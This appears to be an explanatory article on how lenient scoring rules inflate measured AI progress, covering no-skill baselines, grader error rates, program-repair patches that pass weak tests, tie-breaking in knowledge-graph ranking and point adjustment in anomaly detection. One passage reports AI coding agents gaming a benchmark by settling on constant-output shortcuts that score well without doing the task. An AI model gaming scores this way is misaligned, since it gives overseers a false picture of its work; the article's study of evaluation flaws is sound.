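# How lenient scoring rules become standard and inflate measured AI progress

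## What a scoring rule does and how a no-skill baseline tests it

In machine learning research, a scoring rule is the procedure that turns a system's outputs and a set of reference labels into a number. (Statisticians use the term more narrowly, for formulas that grade probability forecasts.) Researchers use the number to compare a new method with older ones, companies quote it when they release a model, and readers outside the field often see only the number. It is useful for these purposes only if the rule rewards skill. Since about 2009, researchers in several fields have found that a commonly used rule also gave high scores to random numbers, constant answers or programs that did nothing.

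Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection*, compared seven published fault detectors on recordings from a scaled-down water treatment plant. Under the field's usual scoring rule, the best detector scored 0.935 out of 1, while random numbers generated without using the recordings scored 0.969. Random numbers cannot detect faults, so their high score must come from the rule, which credited a detector with finding an entire fault if it flagged any single moment of it. A score of 0.935 under this rule therefore doesn't show whether a detector is good or poor.

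### Precision, recall, F1 and the threshold

Suppose a log holds 1,000 sensor readings and experts have marked 100 of them as anomalous. Their marks are the ground truth, the reference against which the rule scores every detector. Ground truth can itself be wrong: Kim and colleagues found readings in the water-plant data that carry the anomaly label but look more like normal operation. Now a detector raises 80 alarms, and 60 of them fall on anomalous readings. A confusion table sets out the four possible outcomes:

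| | Anomalous reading | Normal reading |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 60 | 20 |
| No alarm | 40 | 880 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are right, here 60 out of 80, or 0.75. Recall is the share of true anomalies that the detector found, 60 out of 100, or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or 0.67. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of its two inputs, so high recall cannot make up for very poor precision. Researchers have good reason to prefer F1 to accuracy when the target is rare. This detector classifies 94% of the readings correctly, but a detector that never raises an alarm would classify 90% correctly and have an F1 of zero.

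Most detectors give each reading a score and trigger an alarm when it exceeds a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold removes alarms, which usually improves precision and can lower recall but never improve it. According to Kim and colleagues, researchers in this field set the threshold after inspecting the test data or took whichever value gave the best F1, neither of which a plant operator could do in advance.

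The chance level is the expected score from guessing. On a yes-or-no quiz it is 0.5. For F1 it depends on how common the positive cases are, as *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) showed. If a share b of n cases is positive and a guesser flags c cases at random, on average cb of those flags will be right. The expected F1 is then 2cb / (nb + c), which rises with c. A detector with no skill therefore gets its highest expected F1, 2b / (1 + b), by flagging every case.

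With 10% anomalies, the formula gives 0.18. In the water-plant data, about 12% of the readings are anomalous, so the formula gives 0.22, and random numbers scored 0.216 there when Kim and colleagues switched off the lenient convention. On the other four data sets in their paper, the formula matches the measured random score to within 0.001. But if 80% of the cases were positive, flagging everything would score 0.89, so an F1 of 0.85, which is far above the baseline at 10%, would be below it.

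Random guessers' scores also vary, which matters when researchers try many variants and keep the best. In *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, Yauney and Mimno (2024) calculated the expected score of the best of several random guessers. On 100 yes-or-no questions, the best of ten guessers averages 0.575. They also tested six small language models on 16 tasks, choosing the best of up to 200 prompts each time. Of the 255 results that beat the ordinary chance level, 56 did not beat the expected score of the best random guesser when there were as many guessers as prompts.

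### What a no-skill baseline can reveal

A no-skill baseline is a system that cannot do the task but is scored with the same code as the systems being evaluated. Researchers use random, constant, untrained and inactive baselines, and each can expose a different fault.

Scoring random output shows how high a score guessing can get. *CogArena* (2026), a benchmark that puts AI agents through behavioural experiments, includes a script that presses a random valid key on every trial. In the first run, the script passed four checks too easily, so *CogArena* tightened two of them, dropped one and replaced one.

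Scoring a constant answer shows whether one outcome dominates the labels. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes programming tasks in which AI agents could earn a high score with a constant output. In a task to write a graphics driver, the top three entries scored between 0.71 and 0.76, and about 80% of each score came from a driver whose compile function always failed. The best honest driver scored 0.37. In another task, an interpreter that printed "error" for every input reached 75% of the best honest score. Of 225 agent sessions, 53 ended on exactly that score, which suggests that many agents had settled on the same shortcut.

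A scoring rule that gives no credit to one no-skill baseline can still reward another. Suppose a test pairs each case whose answer is "pass" with one whose answer is "fail", and gives credit only when both verdicts are right. Always giving the same answer earns nothing, but flipping a coin for each case still earns a quarter of the credit on average. *Avalon-M1* recommends automatic tests to check that every stub scores about zero, whether it always answers "pass", always answers "fail" or returns nothing.

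An untrained model is a harder baseline to interpret than random numbers, because its weights are random but its output can still carry information about the input. Kim and colleagues found that an untrained network outputs values near zero, so its "reconstruction error" is roughly the size of the input signal. Faults often involve a sudden jump in a sensor value, so the size of the signal is a fair clue to a fault. Without the lenient convention, this network had an F1 of 0.789 on the water-plant data, higher than five of the seven published detectors. The high score suggests that much of the data set is easy and that training had added little, so the scoring rule is not obviously at fault. Random numbers carry no information about the input, so if they score well, the cause must be the rule or the mix of labels.

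An inactive baseline submits nothing or leaves the environment as it found it. It catches scoring rules that count the absence of damage as success. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent returning empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, which was more than an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed. Some of the tasks ask for things the airline's policy forbids, and the rule counted an unchanged database as a correct refusal. This check takes almost no effort to run, yet at least seven of the ten benchmarks the paper assessed reported no result for a trivial agent.

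### Inflated levels and wrong rankings

A faulty scoring rule can inflate every score, which misleads anyone deciding whether a system is good enough to use. It can also rank systems in the wrong order, which misleads anyone choosing between them. Either problem can occur without the other, and a short formula shows when.

Call a wrong output that the rule counts as right a lenient error, and a right output that it counts as wrong a strict error. Let t be a system's true success rate, s the share of its right outputs that the grader rejects, and l the share of its wrong outputs that the grader accepts. Then:

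apparent score = t(1 − s) + (1 − t)l

The first term is the share of outputs that are right and pass, and the second is the share that are wrong and pass. With t = 0.30, s = 0.02 and l = 0.10, the score is 0.294 + 0.070 = 0.364, and roughly one pass in five is a wrong answer. For a weaker system with t = 0.05, the same grader gives a score of 0.144, which is nearly three times the true value, and two thirds of the passes are wrong.

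Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an equivalent formula for model graders, which are language models that decide whether an output is correct. They point out that the score is too high when the true success rate is below l / (s + l) and too low when it is above. Lenient errors inflate scores most when systems are weak. For the grader in the example, the threshold is 0.83, so a system with a true success rate of 0.95 would score only 0.936.

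The formula also shows why no-skill baselines work. When t is zero, the apparent score equals l, so a baseline that is never right measures the lenient error rate directly. It does so only for the kind of wrong output it produces, because a grader that rejects every blank answer may still accept a fluent wrong one.

If s and l are the same for two systems, the gap between their scores is the true gap multiplied by (1 − s − l). Systems with true rates of 0.30 and 0.50 would score 0.364 and 0.540, which shrinks a 20-point gap to 17.6. The better system still scores higher as long as s + l is below 1. A rule that is equally lenient to every system therefore overstates how good weak systems are but understates the improvement from one system to the next. Measured progress can exceed real progress only if the error rates change between systems, for instance because developers tune their systems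 against the rule and later systems benefit from more lenient errors.

If the grader's error rates differ between systems, the less accurate system can score higher. With s still at 0.02, a system A that is right 35% of the time scores 0.376 if the grader accepts 5% of its wrong answers. A system B that is right 30% of the time scores 0.434 if its wrong answers are more plausible and the grader accepts 20% of them.

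Lee and colleagues found that, in practice, raw scores from model graders can rank chatbots in the wrong order. They took six chatbots that human votes had already ranked and had model graders judge the same pairs of answers, over 100 random splits of the data. The raw scores from Google's Gemini-3-Flash did not reproduce the human ranking in any split, while those from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced it in 86.

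Scoring errors that are too strict can also distort a comparison. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined a public leaderboard on which a general-purpose agent trailed a specialised one by 13 points. The grader ran only when a conversation formally ended, and the leaderboard recorded ungraded conversations as failures. The grader had run on 98% of the specialised agent's conversations but only 51% of the general-purpose agent's. When Liu graded the ungraded conversations, the two agents tied.

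This sort of error does not average out, so collecting more test questions does not remove it. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) simulated graders with various biases, including favouritism towards one system, and found that significance tests on uncorrected scores produced many more false positives.

If s and l are known, one can solve the formula for t: t = (score − l) / (1 − s − l), which turns 0.364 back into 0.30. But researchers have to estimate both rates from a sample that humans have labelled, and the estimates add noise. In the chatbot experiment, the correction raised the number of exact rankings from 0 to 37 for Gemini-3-Flash but cut it from 86 to 46 for GPT-4.1. With four times as many labelled examples, GPT-4.1's corrected scores gave 75 exact rankings, compared with 61 for its raw scores. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*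 (2026) applied the same correction to estimates of how often language models recommend items that are not in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the labelled sample held only three such items, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

### Strict errors and the limits of the method

A lower score can be less accurate than a higher one. If the example grader were replaced with one that accepts no wrong answers but rejects a quarter of the right ones, a system with t = 0.30 would score 0.225, which is further from t than the lenient grader's 0.364. Every no-skill baseline would score zero on the new grader, so the rule would look perfect if judged by baselines alone.

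Some graders are too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a model grader with human raters on answers to questions about statutes. The humans accepted 72.0% of the answers and the grader accepted 62.1%. The grader rejected 15% of the answers that the humans called correct, often because they were accurate but not specific enough, and accepted only about 3% of those the humans called incorrect. Scripted checks can be too strict as well. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 recorded failures of agents that operate web pages and desktop software. In 10.7% of them, the agent had completed the task but the checker rejected its work. In another 4.7%, the task itself was broken. They sampled only failures, so they could not estimate how many recorded successes should have been marked as failures.

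The two errors also have different effects when developers use a grader to train a model. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026), which calls them over-acceptance and over-rejection, says that a lenient grader may reinforce bad outputs, while a strict one can slow learning but does not reward failure. The paper did not measure either effect. It suggests reporting both types of error, because two graders can have a similar F1 against human verdicts even when one mostly over-accepts and the other mostly over-rejects.

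The opposite of a no-skill baseline is to submit the ground truth as if a system had produced it and check that it gets full marks. This can catch some strict errors. *BIABench* (2026), a benchmark for analysing microscope images, runs this test on every task with a ground-truth file and gets a score of about 1.0 each time. It also submits an empty folder, which earns an outcome score of zero. The two runs check both ends of the scale, but they don't cover right answers that differ from the reference, which are the ones that checkers rejected in the audit by Dong and colleagues. Finding those still takes a person who reads the rejected outputs.

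## Program repair and knowledge graphs: two early cases, 2009–2020

One of the earliest cases comes from automatic program repair, a field that builds software to fix bugs in other software without a programmer's help. From 2009, the field's best-known systems counted a bug as fixed once the altered program passed its tests. The problem came to light in 2015, when four researchers at MIT read through the published fixes and found that very few were correct.

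### How GenProg searched for patches

*Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) described the system later known as GenProg. It needs a C program, at least one test that the program fails because of the bug, and some tests that it passes. The passing tests stand in for a formal specification of what the program should do. Few programs have such a specification, but many come with tests, so the method could run on ordinary software.

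GenProg first records which lines each test runs. Lines that only the failing test reaches are the most likely to contain the bug, so GenProg makes most of its changes there. It then makes a population of altered copies of the program. Each mutation deletes a statement, swaps it with another, or inserts a statement from elsewhere in the program, with equal probability. GenProg never writes a new statement, because its designers assumed that a programmer who forgot a check in one place had probably written a similar one somewhere else. It compiles every copy, runs the tests, gives a higher fitness to copies that pass more of them, and carries the fitter copies into the next round. The search stops at the first copy that passes every test, and a final step removes any changes that copy doesn't need to pass.

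The first paper reported repairs to ten programs totaling 63,000 lines of code. A larger evaluation in 2012 reported repairs for 55 of 105 bugs in eight open-source programs, at an average cost of $7.32 each. The evaluation won a bronze medal that year at the Humies, a competition for evolutionary computing results that rival human work, according to SIGEVO's *Bronze Award, 2012 Humies, Scalable Human-Competitive Software Repair* (2014).

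A patch can pass a test without fixing the program. Weimer and colleagues illustrated this with a function that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In Python it would look like this:

```python
def gcd(a, b):
    if a == 0:
        print(b)
    while b != 0:
        if a > b:
            a = a - b
        else:
            b = b - a
    print(a)
```

For `gcd(0, 55)` the function prints 55, which is right, and then subtracts zero from 55 forever. The failing test requires it to print 55 and stop. One extra line is enough to pass:

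```python
def gcd(a, b):
    if a == 0:
        print(b)
    return    # added: nothing below this line runs
    while b != 0:
        ...
```

This version removes nearly all of the function's intended behavior. Given 1071 and 1029, whose greatest common divisor is 21, it prints nothing. The correct fix is to indent the same `return` one step further so that it applies only when `a` is zero. Weimer and colleagues knew of the danger and relied on the passing tests to rule out such variants. A single test that requires the output 21 would rule out this one, but it would pass a test that checked only whether the program ended without an error.

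### Plausible and correct patches

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches from GenProg and two related systems, RSRepair and AE. They called a patch plausible if the patched program gave the right output for every input in the test suite, and correct if it removed the bug. They judged correctness by reading the plausible patches, and they had a test case that exposed the fault in each patch they rejected. For RSRepair, they looked only at the first five patches per bug.

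They also built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It forces a condition to be always true or always false, inserts an early `return`, or deletes a statement. The table counts bugs rather than patches.

| System | Bugs attempted | Reported as fixed | At least one plausible patch | At least one correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
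| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | – | 27 | 3 |

The fall from 55 to 18 is odd, since GenProg was supposed to accept only plausible patches. Qi and colleagues traced it to test scripts that did not check the output. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only that the program finished with exit code zero, which normally means "no error". As a result, 137 of GenProg's 155 libtiff patches gave wrong output on the same inputs used to validate them.

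The PHP interpreter's test script was itself written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the interpreter it had just patched. If the patch broke the interpreter badly enough, the test script crashed. GenProg checked only the part of the exit status that doesn't show a crash, so it counted the crash as a pass. Of 196 PHP patches, 29 were plausible.

The fall from 18 to 2 has a different cause. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to a single deletion or an early exit. Typically, only one test exercised the faulty feature, so removing the feature also removed the failure. One bug in libtiff was a badly written check for integer overflow. The patches removed the check, which reopened a security hole that could let a remote attacker run code. For a bug in the compression program gzip, the patches stopped the program from decompressing ordinary files.

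Kali is close to a no-skill baseline, but deletion is sometimes the correct fix. For two of its three correct patches, the developers' fix also just deleted an `if` statement. Its score therefore shows roughly how many of these bugs a program can fix by deletion alone, and none of the three earlier systems scored higher.

The comparison slightly favors Kali, which ran with repaired test scripts. GenProg's search had often stopped early at a patch that only a broken script would accept, and with working scripts it might have found a better one. Qi and colleagues tested this by repairing the scripts, adding the test cases that exposed the bad patches, and rerunning every search that had produced a bad patch. GenProg found 13 new patches for two bugs, all of them wrong. After they added a test for each of those bugs, GenProg found no patches.

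Part of the explanation is that GenProg could not make most of the correct patches. SPR, a newer system, could in principle generate correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg could make only three of those patches. When correct answers are that rare, a search needs a very strict test. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is correct and the tests accept one in every 1,000 wrong candidates. By the formula in the previous section, about ten of every eleven accepted patches are wrong. A lenient error rate of 0.1% would be excellent for a grader that marks one answer per question, but it is far too high for a program that keeps trying candidates until one passes.

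The MIT group also judged that 36 of the 105 cases labeled as bugs were deliberate changes in what the program did, with no bug to fix.

People had looked at the patches, yet nobody noticed the problem for a long time. In one earlier study, researchers asked programmers to work with some of the patches and concluded that they were as easy to maintain as human patches and took less effort. But a patch that deletes a line can be easy to maintain even if it is wrong. Qi and colleagues point out that the questions were about maintenance, and that nothing in the study indicates whether any participant thought the patches were wrong.

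The GenProg researchers cooperated with the re-analysis, which their published patches and test infrastructure had made possible. Westley Weimer commented on a draft, and Claire Le Goues explained that the libtiff scripts came from libtiff's own developers. Qi and colleagues understood that the benchmark's developers knew of the errors and were correcting them. When the paper went to the publisher, the benchmark's developers had fixed the PHP crash, but the libtiff scripts still checked only the exit code.

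Other work from 2015 used the stricter standard. A separate group ran GenProg, Kali and a third system on 224 bugs in Java programs, examined 42 plausible patches by hand and found only eight undoubtedly correct. Prophet, which learns from past human patches which changes are likely to be right, produced correct patches for 14 of the 105 GenProg bugs. Two of the four MIT researchers had built Prophet, so they had an interest in the change of standard, though they published their patches and test cases for others to check. Developers of today's coding agents still widely treat passing tests as proof of success.

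### Ranking candidates in a knowledge graph

The second case arose from a few lines of evaluation code that put equal scores in a favorable order, rather than from weak tests. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, each made up of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity. NLP-progress, a website that tracks results in language processing, gives the example (Roman Jakobson, born in city, Moscow), where Jakobson is a linguist. Real graphs have many gaps, and researchers train models to fill them in, a task known as knowledge graph completion or link prediction.

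To test a model, researchers hide one entity of a known fact and have the model score every entity in the graph as a possible answer. The evaluation code usually removes any other answers that the data set lists as true. It then sorts the remaining candidates by score and records the rank of the correct one. If the graph lists two children for a person, the model is therefore not penalized for ranking the other child above the hidden one.

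The two standard summaries of these ranks are mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which averages 1/rank over all test questions, and Hits@10, the share of questions on which the correct entity is in the top ten. If a model ranks the correct entity 1st, 4th and 50th on three questions, its MRR is (1 + 0.25 + 0.02) / 3, or 0.42, and its Hits@10 is 0.67. MRR depends mostly on the top few places. Moving the correct entity from second to first adds 0.5 to a question's reciprocal rank, while moving it from 50th to 25th adds 0.02.

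Most of the trouble occurred on FB15k-237, a data set with 14,541 entities. Its makers derived it from FB15k, an older set whose training data contained many of the test facts in reversed form. *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (2020) recounts that a simple rule that looked for inverse relations had matched the best models on FB15k. The field had therefore already dealt with one source of inflated scores when the next appeared.

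### What happens when candidates tie

Defining the rank as a position in a sorted list does not settle how to order candidates with exactly the same score. According to *Understanding the Evaluation*, part of the documentation for the PyKEEN software library, earlier work had handled such ties in different ways, with different results. The code can put the correct entity ahead of all the candidates it ties with, behind them, or at a random place among them.

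The choice of how to break ties matters most for a model that gives every candidate the same score, since its scores give no information about which candidate is correct. If the correct entity is placed first among tied candidates, it ranks 1 on every question, and the model gets a perfect MRR and Hits@10 of 1.0.

With random placement, the correct entity is equally likely to land at any of the n ranks, so the expected reciprocal rank is

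(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / n

For n = 14,541, the sum in brackets is about 10.16, so the result is about 0.0007. Hits@10 is 10 / 14,541, also about 0.0007. If the correct entity is placed last, the reciprocal rank is 1 / 14,541, or about 0.00007. The same useless model can therefore get a perfect score or a score near zero, depending on where the code's sorting puts the correct entity.

Less extreme ties also matter. If the correct entity shares the top score with 125 others, ranking it first gives it a reciprocal rank of 1, while placing it randomly among them gives it an average of 0.04.

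Sun, Vashishth and colleagues (2019), in *A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods*, found that several published models had benefited in this way. They were suspicious because some recent neural networks had made large gains on one data set and none on another. ConvKB's published MRR, for instance, was 22% higher than that of an older network, ConvE, on FB15k-237 but 42% lower on WN18RR, a data set of relations between words. In one example from FB15k-237, ConvKB gave 8,520 of the wrong candidates exactly the same score as the right one. On average, 125 candidates tied with the correct entity under ConvKB and 197 under a related model, CapsE, compared with 0.002 under ConvE.

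The ties came from the ReLU, a common component of neural networks that replaces every negative number with zero. After this step, 87% of the units were zero in ConvKB and 92% in CapsE, compared with 41% in ConvE. With so few active units, many different candidates produced nearly the same internal values and received the same score.

Sun and colleagues reran six models on FB15k-237 from their authors' code, this time breaking ties at random:

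| Model | Published MRR | MRR with random ties | Published Hits@10 | Hits@10 with random ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CapsE | 0.523 | 0.150 | 0.593 | 0.356 |
| KBAT | 0.518 | 0.157 | 0.626 | 0.331 |
| ConvKB | 0.396 | 0.243 | 0.517 | 0.421 |
| TuckER | 0.358 | 0.353 | 0.544 | 0.536 |
| RotatE | 0.338 | 0.336 | 0.533 | 0.530 |
| ConvE | 0.325 | 0.324 | 0.501 | 0.501 |

Ranked by MRR, the three models that had led the table fell to the bottom, and CapsE went from first to last. When Sun and colleagues put the correct entity first among ties, CapsE scored 0.511 and ConvKB 0.407, close to the published figures, so the tie rule accounts for almost all of the difference for these two models. TuckER, RotatE and ConvE scored the same wherever the correct entity was placed among ties, because they produced hardly any.

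KBAT appears in the same part of the table, but its published score came from a different bug, which leaked test facts into the part of training that generates false examples. *Learning Attention-based Embeddings for Relation Prediction in Knowledge Graphs* (Nathani, Chauhan and colleagues, 2019) used ConvKB as the model's last layer, so one would expect ties here too. In the rerun, however, KBAT scored 0.157 under all three tie rules, so tie-breaking does not explain its published score.

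### The reply from ConvKB's author and later practice

Before the re-evaluation came out, users had raised the problem with ConvKB's author, Dai Quoc Nguyen, in a GitHub thread titled *a problem in the eval.py*. One of them pointed out that a model that scored every triple zero would get the best possible result under this code. Nguyen explained that an early version of the code had copied each correct triple several times to fill up a batch. Identical copies should share a rank, so he had treated equal scores as equal ranks. The later code no longer made copies, but it still gave the correct triple the best rank in every tie.

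Nguyen called the re-evaluation unfair because, he said, the problem occurred only on FB15k-237. He was largely right for MRR and Hits@10. The appendix by Sun and colleagues gives ConvKB an MRR of 0.249 on WN18RR when ties are broken at random, compared with a published 0.248. But ConvKB did produce many ties on WN18RR, and they affected its mean rank, which was 1,696 when the correct entity was placed first among tied entities and 5,168 when it was placed last.

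In June 2020 Nguyen released a new implementation in another programming framework to answer the criticism. The ConvKB GitHub page lists an MRR of 0.302 and a Hits@10 of 48.3% on FB15k-237, which suggests that the rerun's MRR of 0.243 somewhat understated the model's performance. The new MRR is still well below the original 0.396, and below ConvE's.

Sun and colleagues recommended random tie-breaking, since someone who has to act on several equally scored candidates can only pick one at random. *MLMLM* (2020), which introduced a model based on a language model, adopted their protocol even though its own model did not have the problem. The software library AmpliGraph went further. Its *Performance* page reports results with the correct triple placed last in any tie, and warns that some published work places it first. Placing it last prevents a model from benefiting when it gives every candidate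 the same score, but is harsh on a model with a few genuine ties.

None of these tie rules addresses another flaw in the same evaluation, which is too strict in one respect. If a model proposes a true fact that is missing from the graph, the code counts it as a wrong candidate. *On Large-scale Evaluation of Embedding Models for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2025) discusses this problem.

The old numbers also continued to appear in later work. *ConvD* (2023), which proposed another convolutional model, lists ConvKB with an MRR of 0.396 and a Hits@10 of 0.517 on FB15k-237 in its comparison table. These are the inflated figures from the original ConvKB paper. On WN18RR, the table lists ConvKB at 0.249 and 0.524, which match the results Sun and colleagues obtained by breaking ties at random.

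## Point adjustment in anomaly detection, 2018–2022

Point adjustment is the rule that gave random numbers 0.969 on the water-plant recordings. If a detector flags any reading inside a labeled anomaly, the rule counts every reading in that anomaly as detected. It leaves all other readings unchanged, and precision, recall and F1 are then computed as usual. Anomaly detection researchers described point adjustment openly in their papers and gave a reason for it, whereas ConvKB's tie-breaking sat in a few lines of evaluation code. The reason was good for the people who first offered it, but it came with a condition that later papers left out.

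### The operators' reason

Xu, Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the Chinese internet company Alibaba introduced the rule in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection via Variational Auto-Encoder for Seasonal KPIs in Web Applications* (2018) to test a detector called Donut. Donut monitored business figures that arrived once a minute, such as page views and orders, for sudden spikes and dips.

Ordinary F1 penalizes a detector for behavior that operators would be happy with. If an outage lasts an hour and the detector flags only the second minute, the operators know about the outage almost at once, but the detector's recall for it is 1/60. Xu and colleagues wrote that operators generally do not care about scores for individual readings and accept an alert anywhere in an anomaly "if the delay is not too long". Other researchers had already proposed metrics that reflect this preference, but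 few people used them, probably because they were too complicated. Point adjustment was meant as a simple substitute.

The paper illustrates the rule with ten readings that contain two anomalies of three readings each. In the table, 1 marks an alarm.

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalous | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
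| Alarm | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alarm after adjustment | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before adjustment, two of the four alarms are right and the detector finds two of the six anomalous readings, so precision is 0.50, recall is 0.33 and F1 is 0.40. Adjustment also counts reading 3 as detected, because the detector flagged two other readings in the same anomaly. Precision rises to 0.60, recall to 0.50 and F1 to 0.55. The second anomaly still counts as missed, and there are still two false alarms.

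Point adjustment can never lower a score, because it adds correct detections and never adds false alarms. If an anomaly spans 500 readings, flagging one of them would earn credit for the other 499, while a false alarm on one normal reading would still count as only one error.

The adjusted score doesn't reflect when the alarm came, so Xu and colleagues reported that separately. For each anomaly that a detector found, they measured the time from the anomaly's first reading to the first alarm, which is one minute in the example. They plotted the average delay next to the F1 scores and judged it acceptable for Donut and two competing detectors, but not for a variant of Donut. However, they set no limit in minutes when they defined the rule. A detector that first raised an alarm in the last minute of every anomaly would still have had perfect recall, and readers could have seen the problem only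 in the delay chart.

### What later papers kept

Over the next four years, the rule spread to larger data sets and more complex detectors, usually without the delay. The original paper had not reported unadjusted F1, and most later papers did not either.

| Detector | Year | Alert delay | Unadjusted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donut | 2018 | condition stated, average reported | not reported |
| OmniAnomaly | 2019 | optional output of the scoring code | not reported on its three data sets |
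| USAD | 2020 | no condition in the benchmark scores | reported on two of five public data sets |
| THOC | 2020 | no condition | not reported on the two data sets with adjustment |
| Anomaly Transformer | 2022 | no condition | not in the main results |

Point adjustment spread first from the Donut paper to the OmniAnomaly paper, which also had Donut's corresponding author, Dan Pei, as an author. OmniAnomaly is a neural network that monitors many measurements at once. It was released with a new data set, the Server Machine Dataset (SMD), recorded on 28 servers at an internet company. The paper also used two NASA data sets, MSL and SMAP, which hold telemetry from a Mars rover and a satellite. Several later projects contain copies of OmniAnomaly's scoring function, one of them with the note "Method from OmniAnomaly". The function can also return the average delay, but the delay does not affect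 the F1 score.

USAD's developers came close to discovering the flaw. They reported only adjusted scores on the OmniAnomaly data sets, but gave both adjusted and unadjusted scores on SWaT, recorded at a water plant, and WADI, recorded on a scaled-down city water network. On WADI, isolation forest, an older method that looks at each reading on its own, had the best adjusted F1, 0.620 against USAD's 0.430. Without adjustment, it scored 0.207, below USAD's 0.233. The developers explained that anomalies in WADI last a long time, so a method that scatters isolated alarms gets credit for a whole anomaly when one alarm hits it, but is penalized for only a single reading when an alarm is false. They treated this as a peculiarity of one method on one data set, but the same reasoning applies to random alarms.

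The USAD paper reports an unadjusted F1 of 0.69 on Orange's own data, where the method might be used in practice. For this setting it also returns to detection delay as a measure, reporting that USAD found every significant incident within 30 minutes.

The THOC paper applied the rule only to the two NASA data sets, on the grounds that a detector does not need to find the exact time point that caused an anomaly. This requirement is weaker than the one Xu and colleagues had described, because it sets no limit on how late the alarm can be.

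By 2022 researchers needed to say little to justify the rule. In *Anomaly Transformer*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2022) called it "widely-used" and cited the Donut, OmniAnomaly and THOC papers. (Jiehui Xu, the first author, is not the Haowen Xu who led the Donut paper.) They justified it by saying that one abnormal reading triggers an alert, which draws attention to the whole anomaly. They reported adjusted F1 scores between 0.92 and 0.98 on five data sets, the highest on each among the 16 detectors they compared.

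The code spread along with the method. DeepOD, a software library for anomaly detection, includes a point adjustment function with a note that it is copied or modified from the code of a 2021 paper by Zhihan Li and others. Li also co-wrote the Donut paper. DeepOD's function has no term for delay.

### The dispute on GitHub

The README file for the Anomaly Transformer's published code, which the open-source software directory Ecosyste.ms reproduces, credits the adjustment to the Donut paper and directs questions about it to a GitHub thread. In *Caution* (2024), the GitHub user subeom527 warned others to be suspicious of the project because its scores dropped sharply without the adjustment.

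According to subeom527, the project's author had answered earlier complaints by saying that point adjustment was widely accepted in the field and useful in industry, where information arrives in real time. subeom527 objected that real-time industrial data has no labels. This is true, so nobody could use the adjustment to improve a detector's alarms in operation. But the objection does not fully answer the operators' argument, because someone who receives one alert can look at the system and find the rest of the anomaly without labels.

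The operators' argument fails because an alert is useful only if operators have grounds to believe it. On data that arrives once a minute, a detector that flags 1% of readings at random raises about 14 alarms a day, whether or not anything is wrong. Some will fall inside a long outage, and point adjustment will give the detector credit for detecting all of it, but operators would have learned to ignore the alarms by then.

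Other users in the same thread had tried the rule on detectors with no skill. One reported that the Anomaly Transformer still scored well with random weights, which anyone could check by commenting out the lines that load the trained model. Another flagged one reading in every 100, regardless of the data, and got "highly satisfactory results". He gave no figures, but the score can be estimated for SWaT, where about 12% of readings are anomalous. If every anomaly lasts at least 100 readings, his method would find them all, with false alarms on less than 1% of all readings, and the adjusted F1 would be about 0.97.

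That user also suggested why the Anomaly Transformer in particular did well. Its formula spreads a fixed total weight over each window of 100 readings, so he thought nearly every window would contain a reading that stands out from its neighbors. If so, the detector would tend to raise at least one alarm in any long anomaly, much as his artificial detector did. He expected performance to fall considerably without this weighting. The Anomaly Transformer paper describes the weighting as a way to combine two kinds of evidence and reports a large improvement from the combination. But its tests used adjusted F1, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

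The user who had tried random weights also found the evaluation method in two more papers, including the one on TimesNet (2023), a general time-series model that shares an author with the Anomaly Transformer. Papers also reused scores. *TSLANet* (2024) and *TVNet* (2025) list identical precision, recall and F1 scores for the Anomaly Transformer on all five data sets, with an average F1 of 0.805, compared with 0.950 in the original paper. The two tables must therefore draw on a common source other than the original results, and they compare new models with a much weaker version of the Anomaly Transformer than the one its developers described.

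Researchers have since returned to the problem of detection delay. *Dual-Score Association-Discrepancy Enhancement for Early-Warning Multivariate Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) modifies the Anomaly Transformer to raise earlier alarms, on the grounds that adjusted scores often do not show whether a detector found an anomaly in time for anyone to act.

### Why random numbers score well

Kim and colleagues worked out how high a random detector can score under point adjustment. Suppose it gives each reading a random score between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and raises an alarm when the score is above a threshold d. Each reading then has a probability of 1 − d of triggering an alarm. The detector misses an anomaly of L readings only if all L scores fall below d, which happens with probability d^L. Since one alarm earns credit for the whole anomaly, the expected recall is

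R = 1 − d^L

If a share g of all readings is anomalous, the adjusted correct detections make up a share gR of the data. False alarms make up (1 − d)(1 − g). Precision is therefore

P = gR / (gR + (1 − d)(1 − g))

As L grows, d^L quickly shrinks toward zero, but the number of false alarms does not depend on L. A random detector with a high threshold can therefore raise few false alarms and still hit nearly every long anomaly at least once.

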